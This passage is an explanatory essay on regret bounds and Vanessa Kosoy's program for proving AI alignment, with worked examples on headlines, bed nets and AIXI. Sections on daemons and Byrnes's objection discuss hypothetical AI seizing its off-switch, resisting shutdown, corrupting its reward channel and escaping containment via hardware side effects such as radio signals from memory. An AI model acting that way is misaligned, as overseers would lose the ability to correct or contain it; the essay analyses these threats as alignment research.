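# Regret bounds as proofs about AI agents, and the gap between a stated and an intended objective

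## What a regret bound says

Regret is the value an agent loses because it did not know its environment in advance. Learning theorists compute it by comparing what the agent earns with what a benchmark, usually the best possible strategy for that environment, would have earned. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on the difference. Learning theorists mostly use such bounds to rank algorithms. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, also want to use them to guarantee how a system will behave before anyone switches it on. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 status report, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a mathematical theory of agents would let researchers prove that a design is aligned within a model. They would then need to become confident in the model's assumptions. How much such a proof is worth depends on choices that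 the definition of regret leaves open.

### Policy, environment and value

At each step, an agent takes an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what the agent has seen so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, based on the same history and the agent's latest action.

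*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial that prepares readers for a newer theory of learning, illustrates the terms with a bird that can step on three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy. So is "two times in three, step on the lever with the best record so far, and otherwise pick at random". Once the policy and the environment are settled, the probability of every possible history follows, and so does the average total reward across those histories. That average is the policy's expected value. For a policy π in an environment μ over T rounds, it is

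V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ is the reward in round 1 and E stands for the average over all the chance events. Regret is then

Reg(π, μ) = max V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. A bird that knew the odds of every lever would earn the first term.

A bird that always steps on lever 1 has zero regret if lever 1 happens to be the best, however few seeds that lever gives, even though the bird has learned nothing. On a machine where lever 2 is best, the same bird's regret grows with every step. An agent can therefore have low regret in a single environment without learning. A regret bound becomes informative when one policy satisfies it across many environments, because only a policy that responds to evidence can do that.

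For runs without a fixed end, theorists often replace the plain sum with a discounted one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the reward in round n the weight (1 − γ)γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one, so regret lies between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 describes an agent that gives substantial weight to rewards in the distant future. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then replaces T. Other papers count losses instead of rewards, which only flips the signs.

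### Four choices inside the definition

V contains a reward function, and the proof holds for whatever function the mathematician chose, whether or not anybody cares about it. That function is the stated objective, while the intended objective is what the designer wants, written down or not. The definition of regret does not connect the two.

A regret bound also depends on the benchmark the agent is compared with. Work on bandits, which are problems like the bird's where an action affects only the current reward, usually compares the agent with the best single action played in every round. A more demanding benchmark can change its choice from round to round. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) calls regret against this benchmark dynamic regret and notes that it is never smaller than regret against the best fixed policy. The benchmark can also be a trusted person. The bound then limits how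 far the agent falls short of that person, but does not establish how good the person is.

A poorly chosen benchmark can make a regret bound meaningless. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes an environment that responds only to the agent's first action. If that action is a certain y, the agent incurs a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise it incurs no loss in those rounds. The standard definition of regret in this literature is how much loss the agent would have avoided by acting differently in each round, if the environment had still reacted to the actions it actually took. An agent that starts with y therefore has zero regret despite losing in every later round, because every alternative would have led to the same loss. An algorithm could even achieve low regret deliberately, by finding an action that makes all the alternatives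 look equally bad.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which scores the benchmark by rerunning the environment from the start with the benchmark's own actions. The definition of Reg above already does this. No algorithm can guarantee good policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. If the environment's memory covers only the last few rounds, an agent can repeat each action until the memory contains only that action, then judge it by its average result. This weakens a typical guarantee from order √T to order T^(2/3), but the guarantee now compares the agent with something it could have achieved. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same benchmark for opponents who adapt to the learner's recent policies. It compares the learner with the best fixed policy, scored against the response that policy would have provoked.

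The third choice is the class of environments. A bound holds for every environment in a hypothesis class, the set of environments that the agent's models or prior allow for, such as every machine with three levers and fixed odds. A learning problem is realizable if the true environment belongs to this class. The bound implies nothing about environments outside the class, and the agent can fail severely in them. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why. A policy may behave absurdly after a particular pattern of observations. If that pattern is very unlikely in every environment in the class, the absurd behavior adds almost nothing to regret within the class. The bound can then still hold, even though the real world may produce the pattern, and so the absurd behavior, every day.

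Last, a bound can hold for every environment in the class or only on average over a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment. Regret averaged this way is called Bayesian regret. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the drawbacks of both kinds of bound. A bound for every environment is only as strong as the worst case allows, even if that case almost never occurs, while an average depends on a prior that may be heavily idealized and that the algorithm may not fully know.

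A bound on average regret also gives a bound on worst-case regret, but a weaker one. Regret is never negative, so if N environments are equally likely, the regret in any one of them is at most N times the average, a step that Kosoy uses in her own theorem. Suppose regret runs from 0 to 1, there are 1,000 equally likely environments, and the average regret is 0.01. The regrets then add up to 10, so the agent could fail completely in ten environments. This matters to a designer who will run the system in one world, because that world could be among the ten. The problem disappears only in the limit. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that, for a countable class in which every environment has nonzero prior probability, Bayesian regret goes to zero as the agent's horizon grows if and only if regret goes to zero in each environment.

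### Rounds, episodes and single runs

Regret bounds come from three kinds of problem, which differ in how long a mistake lasts.

In online learning, the agent makes a choice, suffers a loss, receives some feedback and chooses again. The agent doesn't need to plan, because the theory evaluates each choice given the past and ignores its effect on later rounds. This simplification lets the theory drop nearly all assumptions about where the losses come from. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) covers regret minimization under worst-case assumptions, where the losses may be arbitrary or even chosen by an adversary. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of a benchmark, usually a fixed choice. It can be negative because the agent can change its choice between rounds, unlike a fixed benchmark.

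In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the environment and thereby the rewards available later. Many theorems limit this effect by dividing time into episodes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies agents that act for H steps, after which the environment restarts from a fresh initial state. If ρ* is the best achievable expected reward in an episode and the agent's policy in episode k achieves ρₖ, the regret after K episodes is the sum of the gaps ρ* − ρₖ. A ruined episode adds at most H to the regret and does not affect the state in which the next one starts.

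Some authors still calculate regret episode by episode but don't reset the environment between episodes. As Kosoy points out, they compare the agent in each episode with an optimal policy that starts that episode from whatever state the agent has left. An agent that wrecked its surroundings in episode 3 then has little regret in episode 4, because an optimal policy could not achieve much from that state either.

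A single run without resets is the hardest case and the one most like real-world use. A regret bound for this case needs an assumption about how states connect. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) makes the common assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other in an expected time of at most D, a finite number called the diameter. This excludes traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover lost value.

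The diameter also appears in the bound. For S states, A actions, diameter D and T steps, *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a lower bound of order √(DSAT), meaning that no algorithm can guarantee less regret than that, up to a constant factor. In a very small world with 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, DSA is 100,000. At T = 100,000, the lower bound is then of the same order as T, which is the most an agent could lose. Ignoring constants, no useful guarantee exists for shorter runs.

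### Sublinear regret

Most theorems bound how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. A bound of √T allows a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Kosoy treats sublinear regret as the formal definition of an agent learning its environment, and a hypothesis class is learnable if one learning method achieves sublinear regret in every member of the class.

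This bound concerns average performance in the long run. Unless the theorem also supplies the constants, we can't use it to work out when the agent will be competent. The agent can also keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Dann and colleagues stress that a few severe mistakes and many small ones can produce the same total regret.

Some regret bounds limit expected regret, while others limit regret with high probability, say 99 percent. The second kind places no limit on regret in the remaining 1 percent of runs. An algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still have expected regret that grows in proportion to T if it never learns in those runs.

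### Two headlines

For example, a news site has two headlines for the same article, one plain and one a teaser, and 10,000 visitors who arrive one at a time. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Half of the visitors who see the plain headline click on it, and 60 percent of those who see the teaser do, so the stated values are 0.5 and 0.6 per round. The site's program starts without these numbers. It shows each headline 1,000 times, then shows the one with more clicks to the other 8,000 visitors. Slivkins calls this method explore-first, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls it explore-then-commit.

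Exploration costs 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 clicks, the price of showing the plain headline a thousand times. The program could also end up with the wrong headline. For that to happen, the plain headline must collect at least as many clicks in its thousand showings as the teaser, although on average it collects 100 fewer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random numbers can stray from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than

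exp(−2 × 100² / 2,000) = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045.

A wrong choice would lose another 8,000 × 0.1 = 800 clicks, which adds at most about 800 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.04 to the expected regret. The total is therefore at most 100.04, or roughly 0.01 per round.

That figure depends on the gap of 0.1 between the headlines. For a gap of Δ, the same calculation bounds the regret by 1,000Δ + 8,000Δ·exp(−1,000Δ²). For gaps from 0 to 1, this bound is largest at Δ = 1, where it is about 1,000. The program's regret is therefore at most about 0.1 per round for any pair of headlines, and at most about 0.01 per round for this pair.

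The thousand trials are close to the number the general formula gives. Slivkins balances the regret from exploring against the regret from a wrong choice and gets about T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) trials of each option, or roughly 970 for 10,000 rounds. Regret then grows at the same rate, which is sublinear. Methods that drop an option once the evidence against it is strong enough reduce the rate to about √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

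Now suppose that the editors really wanted visitors to leave the site knowing what had happened, whether or not they clicked. People can learn the news from the plain headline without clicking, and 70 percent of those who see it leave informed, compared with 30 percent of those who see the teaser. The intended values are therefore 0.7 for the plain headline and 0.3 for the teaser, which reverses their ranking by clicks.

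| | Visitors | Clicks per visitor (stated) | Informed per visitor (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain headline | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Teaser | 9,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Program's total | 10,000 | 5,900 | 3,400 |
| Best possible total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Regret | | 100 | 3,600 |

The program behaves exactly as before, and its click regret is still 0.01 per round. Its intended regret is 0.36 per round. Better learning would make this worse. Every showing of the plain headline adds 0.1 to the stated regret and every showing of the teaser adds 0.4 to the intended regret, so in this example

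intended regret = 0.4T − 4 × stated regret.

A program with no click regret at all would have an intended regret of 4,000. One that tossed a coin for each visitor would lose 500 clicks and have an intended regret of only 2,000. The reversal is what does the damage. With intended values of 0.3 for the plain headline and 0.7 for the teaser, the same program would have an intended regret of 400, all of it from exploration. (A general inequality limits how far the two regrets can drift apart by how much the two reward functions differ.)

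### Three questions to ask of a bound

A regret bound is guaranteed to hold only if the environment where the agent runs meets the bound's assumptions. The calculation for the headlines assumed that visitors click independently of one another and with unchanging odds. Suppose visitors tire of teasers and the teasers' click rate drops to 0.2 after the first 3,000 visitors. The program made its choice at visitor 2,000 and never revisits it, so it loses a further 0.3 × 7,000 = 2,100 clicks. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this site because the odds changed.

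The stated objective was not the one the editors intended, and no improvement in the proof would have revealed the difference. The figures 0.7 and 0.3 do not appear in the program, its data or the theorem. They have to come from either a person who checks the reward function or a learning process that gives the agent evidence about what people want.

A high score may not guarantee the property the designer wanted, even when the objective is exactly right. Medical trials were an early motivation for bandit theory, according to Slivkins, so suppose the headlines are replaced with two treatments that cure 50 and 60 percent of patients. The objective is now cures, which is what the doctors want, and regret is again about 0.01 per patient. The method still gives 1,000 people the worse treatment, and about 100 of them stay ill who would have recovered with the better one. A hospital that wanted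 a limit on the harm to any single patient would need a different theorem. So would someone who wanted to know how the agent works inside. The headline program, for example, achieves low regret with two click counts and one comparison, and it contains no model of a reader.

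## The 2018 proposal to prove alignment with regret bounds

In 2018 Kosoy proposed that researchers prove AI systems aligned by proving suitable regret bounds for them. The proposal is part of a program she named the learning-theoretic agenda, after learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can learn and how much data and computation they need. An upper bound on regret guarantees performance as measured by the reward function used to define regret. If that function is aligned, meaning that it expresses what the designer wants, then the bound also guarantees alignment to some extent.

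Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, illustrates the inference with a deliberately silly objective, "don't kill anyone". If an AI provably scores well on that objective, it provably won't kill too many people. Nobody disputes this step, but it is hard to prove that an AI scores well on the objective people intend. The headline program's bound on lost clicks was correct, and the editors still lost most of the informed readers they could have had. The alignment guarantee also holds only "to some extent", because it inherits every limit of the regret bound, including its benchmark and its class of environments.

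### A reward the learner never sees

Kosoy argues that the reward function in a regret bound need not be an input to the algorithm. The theorist uses it to score the agent, which may have to learn about it indirectly. In that case, the theorem establishes that the agent does well by a reward function it was not given. This matters because writing down the right reward function is a large part of the problem, and the argument would have little value if designers had to do that first.

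The headline site can be changed to work this way. Suppose the program ignores clicks and records which headline an editor chooses for each of the first 1,000 visitors. The editor is distracted and picks the plain headline, which is better for informing readers, only 60 percent of the time. The program then shows the other 9,000 visitors whichever headline the editor picked more often. The editor's mistakes result in 400 × 0.4 = 160 fewer informed readers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the program then chooses the wrong headline is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Intended regret is therefore about 160, compared with 3,600 for the program that counted clicks. The new program achieves this without being given the figures 0.7 and 0.3.

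This result needs an assumption about the editor instead of one about the reward function. If the editor likes teasers and picks them 60 percent of the time, the same program almost certainly shows a teaser to every remaining visitor, and intended regret rises to 3,840. Kosoy's early theorem about learning from a human who can take over decisions relied on the same kind of assumption, that the human's most likely action in any situation is the best one. A later version relied instead on the assumption that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action, but the agent in that version also received a reward signal.

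People could also tell a system about their values more directly, for instance by entering a reward by hand. Kosoy sees several problems with this. The reward signal becomes inaccurate if something corrupts the person or the communication channel, and an agent that maximizes the signal has a reason to cause such corruption. For a very long-term goal, the signal may also contain almost no information until the agent reaches the goal.

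Demonstrations avoid some of these problems but reveal only preferences that the demonstrator can act on. In Kosoy's example, someone declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from this whether the person expected to lose, dislikes chess or doesn't want the money. This makes it hard to prove that an AI will learn a person's preferences from demonstrations and then satisfy them much better than the person could. Kosoy tentatively proposed letting the AI give advice and see which advice people adopt. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may still recognize a correct solution, and the AI can infer the task from this.

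### Choosing the guarantee before the algorithm

Kosoy first asks what guarantee an aligned agent should satisfy, then looks for an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm is mainly meant to show that the guarantee is achievable, and she is willing to discard it for a better one. Byrnes calls this approach "desiderata-first" and contrasts it with the more common "algorithms-first" approach, in which researchers take a kind of system that might become very capable, such as a deep neural network, and try to make it safe.

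In a proposal from March 2021, Kosoy began with a requirement and then designed an algorithm to meet it. The requirement, which she called the Hippocratic principle, was that an AI should not make the expected outcome worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had been left to cope alone. Under the algorithm, the user regularly estimates their chances of succeeding or failing at their task within the next hour, day or month. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how the estimates change afterwards.

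In Byrnes's illustration, the AI draws five courses of action from its model of what the user might do in the next hour and takes the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. If her own chance of causing an irreversible failure is at most 1 percent, the chance that any of the five contains one is at most 5 percent, ignoring errors in the AI's model. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The guarantee depends on the user judging her own risks accurately. Stating the requirement first made this assumption visible.

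Kosoy wants proofs because the first attempt to build a very capable AI may be the only one, and because without a theory it is hard to know whether the results of experiments on today's systems will apply to later ones. She accepts unproved shortcuts in the final design if their failure would make the AI less capable but not less safe. She expects to begin with grossly simplified models and remove the simplifications one by one.

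She leaves computing power, among other things, for later. She first asks whether the available data would allow any algorithm, however slow, to satisfy the guarantee. She then asks whether an algorithm could do so in a time that grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses. Such an algorithm can still be far too slow in practice, since there are about 10¹⁵ hypotheses that take 50 bits to describe. Last, she asks for an algorithm that is fast even when there are too many hypotheses to list. In 2018, theorists had such algorithms only for narrow problems, such as environments with few states.

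### The case for a guarantee in each environment

In her 2023 report *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues for guarantees that hold in each environment separately, subject to assumptions about the class of environments. Statisticians call these frequentist guarantees. A designer could instead settle for an agent that does well on average over a prior.

One of her reasons rests on a proposed definition of learning, in which an agent has learned a fact if it behaves optimally whenever that fact is true. A guarantee for each environment then shows which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. A designer who expects an AI to learn human values needs this information to check that the AI will get enough evidence in a practical amount of time.

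Kosoy also points out that we live in only one universe. An agent that is optimal on average over many possible universes has no obvious reason to do well in ours, which may not be among them. Her third argument is that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet we can also write software and design rockets. This hints that intelligence involves some guarantee beyond the environments that shaped it. It is weaker evidence, because evolution produced a great many designs and may have arrived at a prior that suits our world, with no guarantee about other worlds.

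### Hostile agents inside the AI's models

An AI that considers very detailed hypotheses about the world may end up simulating other intelligent agents, some of them hostile. Kosoy calls these agents daemons. Her 2018 proposal treats them in two ways, depending on how they could do harm.

Some act only through the AI's normal outputs, by influencing its predictions and so its choices. Kosoy's example comes from an attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described. A distant superintelligence, which she calls Mu, runs simulations of an AI in surroundings that look just like ours. The AI on Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Mu makes its simulated world diverge from Earth at some crucial moment, in a way that would lead an AI expecting the divergence to do something harmful beforehand.

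Kosoy claims that the regret bound that guarantees alignment in general also rules out this attack. If the AI acts on Mu's hypothesis while it is on Earth, it loses value on Earth, and the bound limits that loss whatever its cause, so nobody has to anticipate Mu. In her design, the AI would let a human decide when the two hypotheses recommend different actions. It would see the human behave as people on Earth do and drop the hypothesis that it is in Mu's simulation.

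The protection depends on how much prior probability the AI gives to Earth. By the same reasoning as for equally likely environments, regret on Earth is at most the average regret divided by Earth's prior probability. With an average regret of 0.001 and a prior probability of one half, regret on Earth is at most 0.002. With a prior probability of one in ten thousand, the bound is 10, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. Kosoy acknowledges that the attack might work if Mu can make its hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. She suggests choosing a prior that makes Earth simpler to describe, for instance by counting the AI's own source code as a single unit of complexity.

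Other daemons could break the boundary between the AI's computation and the rest of the world. A simulated agent might find a flaw in the software running it, or exploit a physical side effect of the computation. Byrnes mentions an AI that manipulates its computer's memory to send radio signals. Regret bounds don't cover such an escape, because in the formula for expected value the agent affects the environment only through its listed actions, and a radio signal from a memory chip isn't one of them. An AI could therefore satisfy its bound while doing damage that the model leaves out.

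For these cases Kosoy suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so that a hostile process inside couldn't make sense of the machine around it. This relies on unproved assumptions about cryptography and physics, and would slow the AI down enormously. Her alternative is to verify the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings in detail. Someone would still have to show that the small amount of information that leaks out can't do much harm.

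Under Kosoy's 2023 definition, an AI is aligned if it maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. The AI may have far more evidence than the user, but it should start from the same prior beliefs. An AI with the right utility function but a very different prior could come to accept a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, including one that contains a hostile agent. The original argument's condition that the reward be aligned is therefore too weak unless the prior is also acceptable.

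### Values that depend on things the agent cannot observe

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that reward depends on what the agent observes. But people care about many things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. Kosoy calls this difficulty the problem of value ontology, where an ontology is the list of things a utility function can refer to.

The obvious solution is to replace the original utility with its expected value given the agent's observations. If U is the utility of a state of the world w, and o is everything the agent has observed, the replacement is

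U′(o) = E[U(w) | o],

where the average uses the agent's prior over worlds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a guarantee in each environment for U′ need not give a similar guarantee for U. The average combines different possible universes, while the guarantee is supposed to apply to the one we are in.

For example, suppose an AI system gives bed nets to 1,000 households, choosing between a standard net and a new one. The standard net protects 60 percent of households from malaria. The new one protects 80 percent if the local mosquitoes are susceptible to its insecticide, but only 10 percent if they are resistant. The system's prior assigns a 90 percent probability to the mosquitoes being susceptible. It receives a receipt for every delivery but never finds out who falls ill. For each household with a new net, U′ is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

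| | Protected, if mosquitoes are susceptible | Protected, if mosquitoes are resistant | Score by U′, in either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard net for everyone | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| New net for everyone | 800 | 100 | 730 |
| Regret of choosing the new net | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A system that always chooses the new net has no regret by U′ in either world. In the world with resistant mosquitoes, it leaves unprotected 500 households that the standard net would have protected. This loss grows in proportion to the number of households, so regret by U isn't sublinear there. The choice is still sensible on average, because its expected regret is 50 households, compared with 180 for always choosing the standard net. But it has no guarantee on regret by U that holds in each world, which is the kind Kosoy argued a theory of agents needs.

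This case is harder for the 2018 argument than the headline site because U′ is calculated correctly from the right objective and a reasonable prior, whereas the editors had the wrong objective. More deliveries don't help, because the receipts look the same whether or not the mosquitoes are resistant. Blood tests would help. If the system gave new nets to 20 households and then tested them, it would expect to find about 16 protected if the mosquitoes weren't resistant and 2 if they were, which is almost always enough to tell the two cases apart. If the mosquitoes were resistant, the test would leave about 10 fewer households protected. A guarantee for U′ carries over to U only if the agent's observations eventually reveal the facts on which U depends, or if those facts don't change which action is best.

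The replacement causes two further difficulties. Theorists need to assume that a utility function has some convenient structure, and an assumption that is natural for U may make little sense for U′. Different agents also observe different things, so if each agent's utility refers only to its own observations, there is no shared basis for asking whether an AI and its user want the same thing.

Kosoy proposes defining reward on hidden states of the world and measuring regret by that reward. The bound would then be about malaria rather than receipts. But such bounds are harder to obtain. Theorists usually need to exclude traps, and with hidden rewards this isn't enough. In the bed net example, no delivery affects later ones, so there are no traps, yet no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in both worlds.

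### Byrnes's objection

AI safety researchers worry about many specific failures, such as an AI seizing control of its off-switch or revising its concepts until its goal no longer refers to what its designers meant. Kosoy's approach deals with such failures indirectly. If seizing the off-switch would lead to a low score, and a regret bound guarantees a high one, then the AI won't seize the switch. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because he thinks it is hard to make any plausible design for a very capable AI accept correction.

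Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography in a comment that Byrnes printed alongside his text. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical assumption holds, without listing the ways someone might attack it. She added that such a proof takes a lot of hard work.

Byrnes's more specific objection is about whether anyone could complete the proof. Suppose a certain kind of AI loses track of its goal whenever its concepts change, unless it has a special component to prevent this. Without the component, the AI will sometimes score badly, so no regret bound can hold for every AI of this kind. A bound can hold only for versions with the component, and proving it requires explaining why the component works. Researchers would therefore have to solve the problem of changing concepts first.

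He expects this of very capable systems because of how they would have to learn. To predict the consequences of a user's ideas better than the user can, as the Hippocratic algorithm requires, an AI would have to come up with new concepts itself. Byrnes thinks this requires trial and error with thoughts, in which the AI sets itself subgoals, plans how to reach them and learns which ways of thinking work. Such a system may discover that controlling its off-switch would help it to keep learning. The danger then arises while the AI is still building its model of the world, before the stage he thinks Kosoy's theory describes. By contrast, he thinks algorithms that only update the probabilities of a list of hypotheses may be safe but not very capable.

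Kosoy disputed this description of her work. She said she was studying a class of guarantees that many kinds of algorithm could satisfy. In her framework, an AI with hidden goals of its own appears as a hostile hypothesis in the prior. She agreed that an AI would have to learn how to direct its own thinking, and said she was already trying to formalize this.

The two positions don't contradict each other. Byrnes accepts that a proved bound would exclude any failure that lowers the score, and Kosoy doesn't claim to have such a bound for a system that directs its own thinking. The cryptography comparison supports her claim about what a finished proof would cover, but it doesn't show that a proof can be found for the systems companies build. Cryptographers design protocols so that they can prove things about them, while engineers developed deep learning largely by trial and error. Kosoy told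 Byrnes that little can be proved about deep Q-learning, a method that trains neural networks to choose actions, because we understand deep learning so poorly.

The off-switch argument also depends on the original conditional's assumption that the reward is aligned. A program that maximizes clicks may well score higher by staying switched on, and a better regret bound would then make it more likely to resist being switched off.

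### The program in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is writing a doctoral thesis on the same subject at the Technion in Israel. The aim hasn't changed much since 2018. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated application to fund a third researcher at CORAL, says the group's theory should eventually allow formal proofs that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. One of the group's three main topics is agents that reason about their own computations, the kind discussed in the exchange with Byrnes. The application also names a candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would identify its user, infer the user's utility function and pursue it. In 2023 Kosoy still called this method informal.

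The group's published theorems concern more basic questions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when such an agent can compute its choices quickly. They find a polynomial-time algorithm for the special case where the reward and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. Its regret over T rounds grows as about √T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

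Sublinear regret alone is too weak a requirement, because a very slow algorithm can meet it by postponing its long calculations until so many rounds have passed that the computing time is small in comparison. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of their problem are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

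Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step toward the learning algorithms that alignment may need, and write that current learning theory probably isn't enough to solve the problem. Their theorem also doesn't require the learner to find out what anyone wants, the requirement that kept the 2018 argument from being empty. The learner knows the reward function from the start and sees every outcome the reward depends on.

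## AIXI and mistakes that cannot be undone

In the bandit problems that Kosoy and Pathak study, a bad choice affects only one round, but in other environments it can harm the agent in every later round. Theorists can use an idealized agent with unlimited computation to show that more computing power doesn't remove this problem.

That agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment ν, the prior weight of ν is

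w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

AIXI gives an environment with a 10-bit program a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI discards programs once they contradict its observations. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the remaining programs. A real computer can only approximate these choices, with no way to tell whether the latest approximation is final. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen still consider AIXI a suitable model of advanced AI, partly because large neural networks also favor simple explanations.

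By definition, no agent gets more reward than AIXI on average over AIXI's prior. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that AIXI satisfies no regret bound across all computable environments, because some of them contain traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot undo.

### Two buttons

In 2018, Kosoy described an agent facing a panel with two buttons, A and B. One leads to heaven, a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to hell, a reward of 0 in every later round. The agent can't find out which is which without pressing one, and if it doesn't choose within a minute, it goes to hell.

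Let X be the environment where A leads to heaven, and Y the one where B does. The agent sees the same panel in both, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. Over the T rounds after the choice,

regret in X = (1 − p)T, and regret in Y = pT.

The two regrets add up to T for every p, so at least one is T/2 or more. No agent can therefore have sublinear regret in both environments. Letting the minute run out is worse, since the regret is then T in both.

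If X and Y are equally likely, the average regret is ½(1 − p)T + ½pT = T/2. This is the lowest achievable average, and every agent that presses a button achieves it. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of T/2 in each environment, while one that always presses A has no regret in X and a regret of T in Y.

Both environments have short programs, so AIXI's class contains them, and adding more environments to a class can't remove the problem. Averaging regret over the prior doesn't help either, because if X and Y each have weight w, the average regret is at least wT, which grows in proportion to T.

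Kosoy also considered a single environment in which a fair coin, flipped after the agent chooses, decides whether the agent goes to heaven or hell. The agent's prospects are the same as before, but its regret is now zero, because even an agent that knew the environment perfectly couldn't predict the coin. Whether a situation counts as a trap therefore depends on which uncertainty the theorist attributes to the agent's ignorance and which to chance.

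### When AIXI stops exploring

AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can determine almost everything AIXI does.

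The construction starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always step on lever 1" for the bird with three levers. It adds an environment to the prior that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and all the ordinary weights are multiplied by ε/2, where ε is a small number. While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can favor one over the other. The probability that departing ends all reward therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), and the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε).

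With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 percent sure that leaving lever 1 leads to hell, and expects less than 0.01 from leaving. It will therefore stay on lever 1 even if that lever releases seeds one time in twenty and the next would release them nine times in ten. A programming language that produces this prior needs at most seven extra bits for each ordinary program. Kosoy calls such behavior "Bayesian paranoia," in which an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell never lifts the arm, and so never finds out otherwise.

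An agent can also stop exploring without such a contrived prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it will always give 0. The agent values each reward 10 percent less for every step it has to wait.

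At the start, the second action has a one in four chance of giving a reward immediately. The value of trying it once is at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first action, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and the value of another try is at most about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action begins to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent receives half the reward it could have received from then on.

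### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality does not rule out this kind of failure. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the difference between the value of its policy and the best value it could still achieve goes to zero with probability 1. This requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret. The benchmark starts from the agent's present situation, as it does when theorists calculate regret episode by episode without resets, so an agent that has pressed the wrong button still meets the requirement. Leike and Hutter listed the requirement as impossible in 2015, but a later agent called Inq meets it with geometric discounting.

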